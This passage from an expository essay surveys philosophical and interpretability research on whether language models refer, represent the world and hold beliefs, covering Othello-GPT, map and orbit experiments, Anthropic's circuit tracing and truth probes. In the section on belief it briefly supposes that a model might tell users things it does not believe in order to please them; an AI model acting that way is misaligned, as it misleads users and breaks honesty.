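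Goldstein and Levinstein do not share that intuition and have no firm view of what the octopus can represent. They accept that it carries information about the catapult, since it can predict what the islanders will say about it. But the story leaves open whether any state inside the octopus is about the catapult and shapes its predictions, and whether any kind of selection produced such a state. They add that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, much as scientists do about things too small to see. If it can, its thoughts need not be limited to signals, even though it has access only to signals.

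### Inheriting a word's reference

Another reply is that the words in the training text already refer to things, and a model can inherit that reference from the people who wrote the text. This reply rests on externalism, a theory developed by Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam in the 1970s, which holds that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. In Kripke's simplified picture, someone names a thing, others learn the name from them, and the name passes from speaker to speaker down to the present. A later speaker can use the name to refer to the thing while knowing almost nothing about it.

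Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this to language models. They describe Luke, a logic student who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says he proved that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats this in a text message, he says something false about Peano, because Gödel proved it. So "Peano" in his message refers to Peano, even though Luke's only real belief about Peano is false and fits Gödel better. If ants crawling through sand happened to trace the same sentence, it would not be about anyone. Luke, unlike the ants, belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

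Putnam's examples are about kinds of things. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but they are wrong when they call an elm a beech, because they use "beech" for whatever the experts call a beech. Putnam also imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had matching beliefs about what they called "water", but the word referred to different liquids because each group had learned it around a different one.

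If this is right, it does not matter that a model has never seen Ulaanbaatar. People named the city and wrote about it, and the model learned the name from their writing. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the question is whether a model belongs to the community that uses the name. They leave this open, but think the fluency of current models is evidence that they do. They also imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with a text screen as his only connection to the world. If he learned to use the screen well, most people would probably accept that he was referring to Peano when he wrote the name "Peano".

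The most disputed point is whether a speaker must intend to refer. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, quotes Kripke's requirement that anyone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. The philosopher Gary Ostertag argues that this requirement is a problem for the claim that models' words refer. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention cannot be very demanding, since small children use names successfully without thinking about reference. They leave open whether a model could have even a simple, implicit intention.

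Others try to do without the intention to preserve a name's reference. Millière and Buckner describe a proposal by Koch, who argues that a model's design can take the place of this intention. Kripke wanted to make sure that later uses of a name stay in line with earlier ones, and developers build models to continue the patterns of past text. Pepp drops the requirement and argues that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass on a name's reference. A model also may not repeat the same *words* as its sources, since it assembles a name such as "Ulaanbaatar" from tokens. This looks like a smaller obstacle, because printing presses and typewriters also build words out of parts.

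Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald raise a harder case. A model can draw a picture out of keyboard characters and make up names for the picture's parts. No earlier writer used those names for those parts, so the model can't have inherited their reference. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that such a model may have intentions after all, if attributing them best explains its behaviour. Pepp suggests that it may have some simpler capacity to keep a particular thing in mind.

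Even if a model's words refer, that does little to show that the model knows anything. The name "Ulaanbaatar" in a printed atlas also refers to the city, but the atlas has no internal states that use the information. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers. They also note that Bender and Koller's main claim is about what a model can learn from text. A word could refer to a city even if the system producing it had learned nothing about what the word means. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) likewise argues that models may have a derivative kind of reference through language, without perception or understanding.

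### Meaning from a word's role

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill offer a reply that does not depend on reference. They point out that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists, and that nobody can point to justice either. These terms seem to get their meaning from their connections to other concepts, as in Block's theory. People use their concepts when they write, so text contains much evidence about how those concepts are connected, and a model can learn the connections from it.

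The reply assumes that a model learns the right kind of connections, which in Block's theory are inferences and links to the senses and to action. "Mongolia" and "Ulaanbaatar" often occur together, but so do "salt" and "pepper", and nobody infers one from the other. As Millière and Buckner observe, it is unclear whether training produces real inferential roles or only an imitation of them, and a model that processes only text has no obvious counterpart to the senses in Block's account. Block wondered whether a concept's role is its content or only helps to determine it.

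Inferential role theory also faces a problem known as holism. If a concept's meaning depends on all its connections, then learning one new fact about Mongolia slightly changes what "Mongolia" means, and no two people mean quite the same thing by it. Inferential role also seems unable to fix what a name refers to. In a version of the Twin Earth thought experiment, the word "Ulaanbaatar" has exactly the same connections for the people of a twin Mongolia as it has for us, but it refers to their capital instead of ours. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that inferential role can fully account for the meaning of only a few words, such as "and". The theory does better as a partial account of what it is to have a concept, and it could be combined with a causal theory of what the concept refers to.

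### Functions acquired in training

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's internal states, and not just its words, can be about the world. They accept that a representation must meet the information condition and have a function, and they try to show that a model's internal states can do both.

Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a state can carry information about the world through an indirect link. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have read or heard about it. Similarly, a model learns from text written by people who dealt with the world, and the patterns in that text reflect what they found. They add that a state can represent something that neither caused it nor resulted from it. A barometer represents a coming storm because a fall in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm.

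The function is harder to establish. In pretraining, a model succeeds by predicting the next token, which seems to give its states only the function of tracking text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore turn to post-training. They describe a simplified case in which judges compare pairs of answers and choose the more accurate one, and training then makes the chosen answers more likely. If one answer names Ulaanbaatar as the capital of Mongolia and the other names Karakorum, the judges choose Ulaanbaatar because it is the capital. Whether an answer succeeds now depends on facts about Mongolia as well as on patterns in text. States that help the model give accurate answers survive this training because of the information they carry, which is how the frog's state acquired its function.

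The argument assumes that this training selects states for accuracy, but the judges can reward only what they believe to be accurate. If most of them thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, the training would favour "Sydney". The function of the model's states could then be to track what judges will accept, in which case a model that answered "Sydney" would not have misrepresented anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that judges are usually right about simple facts, just as small moving things were usually food for frogs, and that this explains why states that track the facts do well. This reply works better for capital cities than for questions that judges often get wrong.

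It is also unclear how many states the argument covers. A model probably learned the capital of Mongolia in pretraining, and perhaps no judge compared two answers about it. Post-training may still have given a function to a general mechanism for recalling facts, which produces the state behind "Ulaanbaatar". But if it gave a function only to the states involved in the questions the judges saw, much of what a model appears to know would have no content of this kind. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining alone can give states a function of tracking something other than text, at least in narrow domains such as board games.

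Wojciech Kryszak raised an objection in response to Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post about their paper. Engineers also tune simple automatic controllers until their internal states guide them to success, so the theory seems to imply that those devices have states with content too. Defenders of the theory can accept this. Goldstein and Levinstein allow that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions to some degree, but hold that language models meet them to a much higher degree.

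Harnad rejected the argument in *Vector Grounding?* (2023). He agreed that most words can get their meaning indirectly, through other words, but not that all can. He estimated that someone who had grounded about 1,000 words directly, by recognising and handling the things they stand for, could learn the rest of the dictionary from definitions. Blind people can learn about colour from what others tell them because they have already grounded enough words in their own experience, whereas a model trained only on text has grounded none. He would take the claim more seriously for a robot that learned to recognise and handle things for itself.

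Coelho Mollo and Millière reply in effect that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for representation. A model that processes images could still track only patterns of pixels, unless its training selected states for what they indicate about the things in the pictures. But they also describe newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that developers train on images, language and movements together. Some of their internal states survive training because they help a robot act successfully. These systems come closer to what Harnad asked for, and also fit the selection theory better than a model that only answers questions.

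The two sides differ partly over what they are trying to explain. Harnad wants to know what would make words mean something *to* the model, while Coelho Mollo and Millière want to know what would make its states *about* something, which they say is not enough for knowledge or understanding. They also warn that a model's states may have content that matches no human concept. The state that produces the answer "Ulaanbaatar" might be about the city, or about some feature that people have no word for and that happened to accompany the right answer in nearly every training case. To find out which, researchers would have to probe and alter the state across many questions about Mongolia, including some unlike any in the training text.

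## Do language models represent the world?

Researchers who look inside language models for states about something beyond text often say they are looking for a "world model", a term with several meanings. Millière and Buckner start with a minimal one, building on work by Yildirim and the philosopher L.A. Paul. A system has a minimal world model if the relations among its internal states mirror those among things in its environment, and if its success at some task depends on that match, as a walker depends on an accurate map.

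Some researchers require more of a world model. A *coherent* world model follows the rules of its whole domain, so two routes to the same town, for example, always lead to the same state. A *planning* world model lets the system work out the effects of an action before anyone takes it. A road atlas with a few contradictory pages is not coherent, but it could still serve as a minimal world model for a driver who relies on it.

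### Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence for a minimal world model comes from a small network that learned the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A game transcript lists only the squares played, such as "F5 D6 C3". It does not give the colour of any disc, and a single move can flip discs placed much earlier.

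Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. They did not give it the rules or any information about the board, not even that C4 is next to B4. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any of the games that open with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate on games outside its training data was 0.02%.

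The researchers then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's activations. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong more than 20% of the time. More complex probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time at best, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

To test whether the network used this information, they altered its activity until the probe read one square differently, for instance as black instead of white. Flipping a disc changes which moves are legal, so they compared the network's new predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal ones it missed. The network made an average of 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 if the alteration had had no effect. The method also worked for boards that no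 legal game can produce, with 0.06 errors against 2.59.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers an analogy. Suppose you are playing Othello and something out of sight keeps calling out moves, nearly all of them legal. You go to look and find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your board. The probe is like finding the seeds, and the intervention is like swapping one seed for the other kind and hearing the next call change to match the new layout.

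*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained why the linear probes had failed. The network sorts discs by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is or the opponent, rather than by colour, so the label for every disc switches after each move. Linear probes trained to look for "mine" and "yours" were right up to 99.6% of the time. The researchers could also flip a disc in the network's internal board by adding a single list of numbers to its activity, which left only 0.10 errors per case. A probe can therefore fail because researchers have chosen the wrong categories, even when the network contains the information.

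Othello-GPT therefore has a minimal world model. Its internal board matches the real state of the game, and its predictions depend on that match. But a computer program generated the 20 million games, without a physical board. The experiment shows that a network can recover a hidden structure from sequences of symbols that never describe it, but not that the network's states are about wooden discs, or that a model trained on ordinary text does the same for cities.

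The result holds for more than one network design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, on Othello and found that all of them learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy.

### One set of rules or many?

A person who knows the rules of Othello can work out the board from any list of moves by applying the same few rules to each move. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on a summer 2024 project, suggests that Othello-GPT instead uses many separate rules of thumb, each covering a small part of the board. One is roughly that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule gives the wrong answer when B4 or C4 belongs to the current player, and later layers then have to correct it.

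The researchers found similar shortcuts in how the network chooses moves. Individual units in three of the network's layers almost perfectly detected about three-quarters of the 1,036 arrangements of discs that can make a move legal. Other units responded mainly to how many moves the players had made, which is useful because nobody can reach a corner in the first few moves. Their best guess was that the network contains only a collection of independent rules, although they could not rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm.

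This does not undermine the evidence for a minimal world model, because many of the rules serve to work out the board. It does count against a coherent one, which is how Millière and Buckner interpret it. Readers of the report replied that a compact algorithm might look like a collection of rules of thumb when a network implements it. The obvious method updates the board one move at a time and can take 60 steps, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it has to do many checks at once. An ordinary computer program for finding legal moves also runs a long series of local checks. Researchers can test from outside the network whether the rules together form a coherent model.

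Nanda and colleagues also found that the network does not rely only on its internal board. From about the middle of a game onwards, it often identifies the legal moves in a layer before the one where it completes the board. By then few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough to predict them. But when the researchers altered the internal board late in the game, the predictions still changed to match, with only 0.112 errors per case.

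### Good directions from a bad map

A program can score highly on making legal moves in a game without representing the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and may choose any column with space left. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move more than 99% of the time.

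Their tests for coherence cover more than the next move. A coherent model should allow the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state, and a different set of continuations after each of two sequences that lead to different states. The researchers applied these tests to networks they had trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, whose real street map has 4,580 intersections. The networks gave a valid next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. Probes could apparently read the taxi's current location from the networks' activity.

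Yet the networks did badly on the new tests. The researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' directions and found streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. These flaws caused the networks' route planning to break down when the researchers introduced detours. Someone who judged such a network only by ordinary trips would think it had a good map of the city.

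A version of Othello-GPT trained on 20 million random games passed the same tests, but a version trained on far fewer championship games failed. Expert players avoid most legal moves, so championship transcripts contain much less evidence about what the rules allow. Coherence seems to depend on how fully the training data cover a domain, not only on the kind of network.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used a more demanding test. The researchers reasoned that a network with a world model should use it to learn new tasks from little data. They randomly labelled each Othello board 0 or 1, trained networks on 100 examples at a time, and checked whether the networks gave the same answer for different sequences of moves that led to the same board. The networks often did not. They tended to treat two different boards alike when the same moves were legal on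 both. When trained to output the whole board, networks often produced boards with some discs wrong but the right set of legal moves.

The same study also contains evidence on the other side. When the task was to tell whether black or white had more discs, a network already trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a network of the same design without that training. The first network had evidently learned something about the board that it could use for a new task, even though it did not rely on the exact board in every task.

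Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain this uneven picture by how the network is trained. Training directly rewards the network for tracking a disc that affects which moves are legal now, because that helps with the next prediction. The network can also learn to track a disc that makes no difference yet, but only indirectly, in two ways. Later predictions can draw on information the network computed earlier in the sequence. The network also uses the same weights at every position, so a method it learns where a disc matters will also run where it does not. Rofin and colleagues found that probes read the less useful squares better than chance but worse than the useful ones, and that the gap grew in the deeper layers. So training to predict the next token can produce a representation of the world that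 is most accurate about the features that will soon affect the text.

### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, and he could predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained why. The gravitational force between two bodies follows the law

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Newton's law yields Kepler's ellipses, but it also applies to problems that have nothing to do with orbits.

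Vafa, Chang and their colleagues asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law of gravitation. They trained one on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 means the predictions fit the true values exactly). They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fit its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), didn't include the distance between the bodies. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when the researchers applied it to a simple system that had access to the true masses and positions.

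They also ran a small test on three of the best general models of mid-2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each received a planet's position at 450 moments, with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the missing forces. Most of the results were poor. These models can state Newton's law when asked, but the results suggest that they did not apply it here. However, the prompt did not tell them that the numbers were forces, so they may have failed to recognise the problem. Developers have since replaced all three with much stronger models.

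*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the orbit network's failure partly to how Vafa and colleagues encoded its data. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. Before training, the tokens for two neighbouring positions had no more in common than those for opposite ends of the solar system. The network had to learn which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly, so it lacked the accurate distances it needed to compute gravity.

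Liu and colleagues trained new networks on simplified orbits. They supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with a little random noise so that the networks learned to recover from small errors. They then varied how many past positions a network could use:

| Past positions available | Fit of probes for the shape of the ellipse (R²) | Fit of probes for gravitational force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
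| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

Given a long history of positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler did, but given only two, it seems to compute the force, as Newton would. Liu and colleagues relied on probes, so they showed that the networks contain this information but not that the networks use it.

The networks with the longer history also predicted better, so training for accurate prediction does not always favour the deeper theory. But an ellipse is a real feature of an orbit, so a network that tracks it represents something true about the planet, even if it does not represent gravity. People also knew where Mars would appear in the sky long before anyone knew why. The orbit experiments count against the claim that good prediction guarantees a grasp of the underlying laws, which is much stronger than the claim that the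 network represents the world at all.

### Models trained on ordinary text

Apart from those three, each network so far learned about a single narrow domain in which researchers knew the exact truth. General models are harder to study because nobody can write down the complete state of the world that their training text describes. One solution, used in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), is to describe a small world in the prompt. A model has to infer the layout of an invented world from observations and then carry out a different task in it. It counts as having a world model only if its internal states pass both a probe and an intervention. As the title indicates, a few worked examples can lead models to use such representations. This suggests that a model may have information about a world without using it in every task.

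Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for what a model retains about the real world from its training text. They gave the names of places, people and events to Llama-2, a family of general models that Meta released in 2023. *From Tokens to States* (2026) reports that they found linear representations of geographic space and calendar time, meaning that a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model gives a place's approximate latitude or longitude, and another gives an approximate date. The model had processed text in which people mention nearby places together and describe where they are, but nobody had trained it to produce a map.

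Such a map preserves structure, which is one of two requirements for a minimal world model. The other is that the language model uses the map. Researchers could test this for Mongolia by shifting the model's state for Ulaanbaatar towards the coordinates of Paris and checking whether its answers about distances and time zones change to match. Millière and Buckner consider it more controversial to claim that general models exploit a match with real-world structures than to claim that Othello-GPT exploits a match with its board.

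The evidence that language models use their representations is stronger for individual facts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The right answer is Austin. The model could have learned a direct association between "Dallas" and "Austin", or it could first have worked out that Dallas is in Texas. To find out which, the researchers replaced parts of the network with a more readable substitute made up of units called features. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of Texas. They then traced how the features influenced one another from the question to the answer.

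They found the following steps:

1. The word "Dallas" activates features connected with Texas.
2. The word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital city.
3. These two groups together activate features that favour the answer "Austin".

A more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" operated alongside these steps. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California in the original model, it answered "Sacramento".

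This experiment shows that the model has a state for Texas that is separate from the word "Texas", which does not appear in the prompt, and that it combines this state with a request for a capital. If the model recalls the capital of Mongolia in the same way, replacing its state for Mongolia with its state for Kazakhstan should make it answer "Astana". A model that had merely stored the sentence "The capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar" as a string of words would have no such state to replace. However, Anthropic's researchers said that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and explaining how the model recalls one fact about Texas does not show that it recalls every fact in the same way.

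The Dallas experiment is evidence that the language model has a minimal world model of a small part of geography, covering which state a city is in and what that state's capital is. It does not test whether the model's geography is coherent, which would require something like the Manhattan tests, with many ways of reaching the same fact.

### Can models run the world forward?

There is less evidence that language models use a world model to plan. Othello-GPT uses its internal board to choose the next move, but Millière and Buckner know of no evidence that it plays out future moves on that board. Its training did little to encourage such planning, because the games were random and winning was not the objective.

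Findings on general models are mixed. Researchers can often use a model's activity to predict some of the words it will produce shortly afterwards, which could mean that the model plans ahead. Rofin and colleagues tested this idea on Gemma 2, a Google model, using features that mainly affect later words. If the model were planning ahead, these features should be especially helpful for predicting the next few words, but they were less helpful than features that mainly affect the very next word. Rofin and colleagues conclude that this kind of look-ahead is a by-product of nearby words requiring similar information.

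But Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned ahead when it wrote rhyming verse. Features for possible rhyming words, such as "rabbit", were active before the model began the second line of a couplet. When the researchers suppressed that word, the model wrote a different line that led up to another rhyme. The two results are compatible, since a model may plan only when a task demands it. Choosing a rhyme in advance is planning about text, though, and does not require the model to simulate events in the world.

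Engineers already use language models as simulators. In AI research, *world model* has an older meaning, a system that predicts the consequences of an agent's actions so that the agent can plan or learn without trying everything for real. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) lists recent uses of this kind in web navigation and in training agents in artificial environments. It also describes a new system in which a language model estimates the results of proposed AI experiments from the records of earlier ones. A model must predict some consequences correctly to be useful in this role. But it may do so by writing out its predictions as text, and the Manhattan networks showed that good predictions do not reveal whether there is an internal model of the situation behind them.

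*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) is more sceptical, describing language models as "often reactive rather than truly predictive". It cites studies from 2023 and 2024 as evidence that models fail to keep track of changing situations and to reason through several causal steps, but the best models have improved greatly since then. Most of the evidence from inside models is also old. Llama-2, Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku are all much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so even if any of them lacked a planning world model, that would not show that current models lack one.

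L.A. Paul, whose work with Yildirim informs the minimal definition, has said that language models seem to lack world models. If she means minimal ones, the evidence is against her. Othello-GPT has one, and the Dallas experiment is good evidence that a general model has one for at least some facts about places. If she means a coherent model of the whole world, she may well be right, since even networks trained on a single city or a single law of physics have failed to model it coherently. But few people would meet that standard either. Many who can name the capital of Mongolia could not draw the country's borders or say which of its towns lie north of the capital, and their mental maps of the world probably contain contradictions too. To represent the fact that Ulaanbaatar is the capital, a model needs to have states for the country, the city and the relation between them, and to use them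 together, but it does not need a complete and consistent map of the world.

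## Do language models have beliefs?

A language model can represent Ulaanbaatar as the capital of Mongolia without believing it. People represent many things they do not believe, such as the plot of a novel or a claim they are about to refute. When a user's story moves Mongolia's capital to Karakorum, the model also represents Karakorum as the capital. To believe something is to take it to be true, and philosophers disagree about what else belief involves.

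### Three accounts of belief

Representationalists such as Fodor and Dretske hold that believing something means having an internal state that represents it and plays the right part in thought and action. A woman who believes that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia has such a state in her memory. If she wants to visit the Mongolian parliament, that state and her wish together lead her to buy a ticket to Ulaanbaatar. She can also represent the capital as Karakorum by imagining that it is, but this won't lead her to buy a ticket there.

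Dispositionalists define belief by how a person tends to behave, whatever goes on inside. The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel includes tendencies to think and feel as well as to act. Someone who believes that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia will usually say so when asked, conclude that foreign embassies are there, and feel surprised if an atlas names another city. When someone fits only part of such a pattern, Schwitzgebel thinks there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether they have the belief.

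Interpretationists, including Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well enough. Beliefs and desires have to be attributed together, because the woman's ticket is evidence that she thinks the parliament is in Ulaanbaatar only if she wants to go to the parliament. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that, on this view, the system's internal states do not directly matter.

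A representationalist will therefore want to examine the network, while the other two will want to see how the model behaves in many situations.

### From answering a question to having a mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start from much simpler evidence. When someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, they argue, anyone can observe that it understands the question. They build on such observations roughly as follows:

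1. The model answers questions.
2. Answering a question makes sense as an action only if whoever does it has suitable beliefs and intentions, such as a belief about the answer and an intention to give it.
3. So the model has beliefs and intentions, along with whatever other mental states these require.

Millière and Buckner trace the second step to holism, the view that mental states come in networks rather than one at a time. Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires, goals and knowledge.

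Sceptics usually object that models lack something that belief or desire requires, such as a body or the capacity for pleasure. Cappelen and Dever reply to any such objection that either the missing thing is not required or models have it. Suppose a sceptic says that nothing can have desires unless it can feel pleasure. A defender can point to theories of desire that do not mention pleasure, or argue that something in the model counts as pleasure. The defender can also argue that if the model obviously wants to help, and wanting requires pleasure, then the model must feel pleasure. Cappelen and Dever also respond to the objection that models cannot know anything because they have no justification.

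Like Millière and Buckner, they reject the inference that a model is "just" autocomplete because it works by predicting text. They also warn against treating strange mistakes as proof that a model has no mind. Small children make things up and give irrelevant answers, but nobody concludes that they have no thoughts.

The first step of the argument is the most vulnerable. People say that a calculator gives the answer to a sum, but few think it has beliefs. If answering in a fuller sense requires beliefs, anyone who doubts that models have beliefs has the same reason to doubt that they answer in this sense. Watching a model reply "Paris" will not settle the matter. Cappelen and Dever argue that people who say ChatGPT understands their questions mean it literally, and are not speaking loosely or pretending. But people can mean something literally and still be wrong, as they were when they said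 that the sun goes round the earth.

### Are the answers stable enough?

Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. They accept that models have internal representations, but ask whether models act in an organised enough way to have beliefs and desires. They do not think it matters that most models act only by producing text, since a person who did everything by typing could still have beliefs. Coding agents, models that carry out long programming tasks, divide a job into parts, run tests and change their plans when a test fails. A natural explanation is that the agent wants to finish the job and believes that a certain file contains the error.

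But an agent gets its goals from a user's instructions and often starts each session with no memory of the last. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite Millière's argument that post-training produces only shallow tendencies, which vary with the prompt. An agent's apparent goals may be a patchwork of influences from its training and instructions.

They think instability may be the most serious problem. If a model gives one user "Ulaanbaatar" and another "Karakorum" in answer to almost the same question, it is hard to tell which city it believes is the capital of Mongolia. One reply is that each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs, which raises the question of what the believer is. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it does not believe. The second reply needs independent evidence of what the model believes, because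 otherwise its defenders could explain away any inconsistent answer as a lie.

A related objection draws on the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that a belief must be able to change in response to evidence. A model's weights do not change after training, so it might seem to have no beliefs by her standard. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can respond to evidence within a conversation. If they are right, the model's current state could be a belief even if the information stored in its weights is not.

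They conclude that the evidence about belief is inconclusive, but that representationalists are in a better position than interpretationists to settle the question. Researchers have less behavioural evidence about models than about people, but they can inspect everything inside a model.

### Four criteria for a belief inside a network

To find a belief by looking inside, researchers need to know what would count as one. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for an internal mark that tags a sentence as true or false, or as likely to some degree. They propose four criteria:

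- **Accuracy.** On subjects where the model ought to be right, the mark mostly matches the truth.
- **Coherence.** If the mark says "true" for "Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia", it says "false" for "Ulaanbaatar is not the capital of Mongolia" and "true" for "Mongolia's capital is Ulaanbaatar". It also works for sentences joined by "and" or "or".
- **Uniformity.** Researchers can read the mark in the same way whether the sentence is about cities, numbers or plants.
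- **Use.** The model relies on the mark when it produces text.

The criteria are all matters of degree, and people do not meet them perfectly either. Davidson's account of interpretation helps explain why accuracy is required even though beliefs can be false. He argued that someone interpreting an unknown language has to assume that its speakers are right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, before identifying their mistakes. Uniformity is required partly for the researchers' benefit. If a model tracked truth in one way for cities and in another for numbers, Herrmann and Levinstein would say that it had beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of truth.

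Early attempts to identify beliefs in language models relied on one criterion at a time. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones using a model's internal activity. The probes were very accurate, but the sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested such probes on sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% (guessing would give about 50%). Accuracy fell even for probes trained on some other negated sentences.

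The probes had evidently learned to detect something that accompanies truth in simple sentences, perhaps whether a sentence mentions things that are associated with each other. "Ulaanbaatar" and "Mongolia" are just as closely associated in a sentence that denies the connection.

In 2022, Burns and colleagues instead used coherence, searching for a pattern that behaved consistently across a statement and its negation, so nobody had to label sentences as true or false. But other properties besides truth behave this way, since what most Westerners believe and what is true in a particular work of fiction are also fairly coherent. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method, too, was unreliable when they rephrased sentences with negations.

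Marks and Tegmark made some progress later in 2023 by looking for patterns that hold across negated and combined sentences. They found that the direction in a model's activity that separates true from false statements about cities can differ when the statements are negated. This helps explain why a probe trained only on plain statements misreads negated ones. Researchers can read both kinds by looking for both directions, although needing two is weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark also shifted a model's activity along such a direction and got the model to treat false statements as true, which is evidence of use.

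Researchers can easily add negated sentences to a probe's training data, but other properties are harder to separate from truth. Probes can be trained and tested only on settled facts, nearly all of which most experts accept and websites repeat. A probe that classifies all of them correctly might still be tracking what people say rather than what is true.

It is also difficult to test whether a model uses a representation. If researchers change a noun from singular to plural inside a model, they know which verb form should follow. Beliefs don't determine output as directly, because an honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from knowing the capital of Mongolia but would say different things about it. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking for a loss of skill. If researchers shift the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", the model should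 start giving worse advice about what to carry in the rain.

### Facts a model encodes but does not say

Some information about truth never reaches a model's answers. To measure it, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. They pair each right answer to a question with each plausible wrong one, and calculate

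K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

Suppose "Ulaanbaatar" and the older spelling "Ulan Bator" are the right answers, and "Karakorum" and "Darkhan" are the wrong ones. Matching each right answer with each wrong one gives four pairs, so a method that scores the right answer higher in three of them gets K = 0.75. The scores can be external, based on the probabilities the model gives to its own words, or internal, based on a probe of the model's internal states.

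The researchers gave three small models about 1,700 questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. The questions were about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and were hard to answer by guessing. In every model, the probe ranked answers better than any outside method, with an average K about 40% higher. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

On about 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Counting only the cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1% lowers the figure to 7.2%. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma strongly favoured "BMW", probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58, and never produced the full answer "Volvo Buses", which the probe ranked first.

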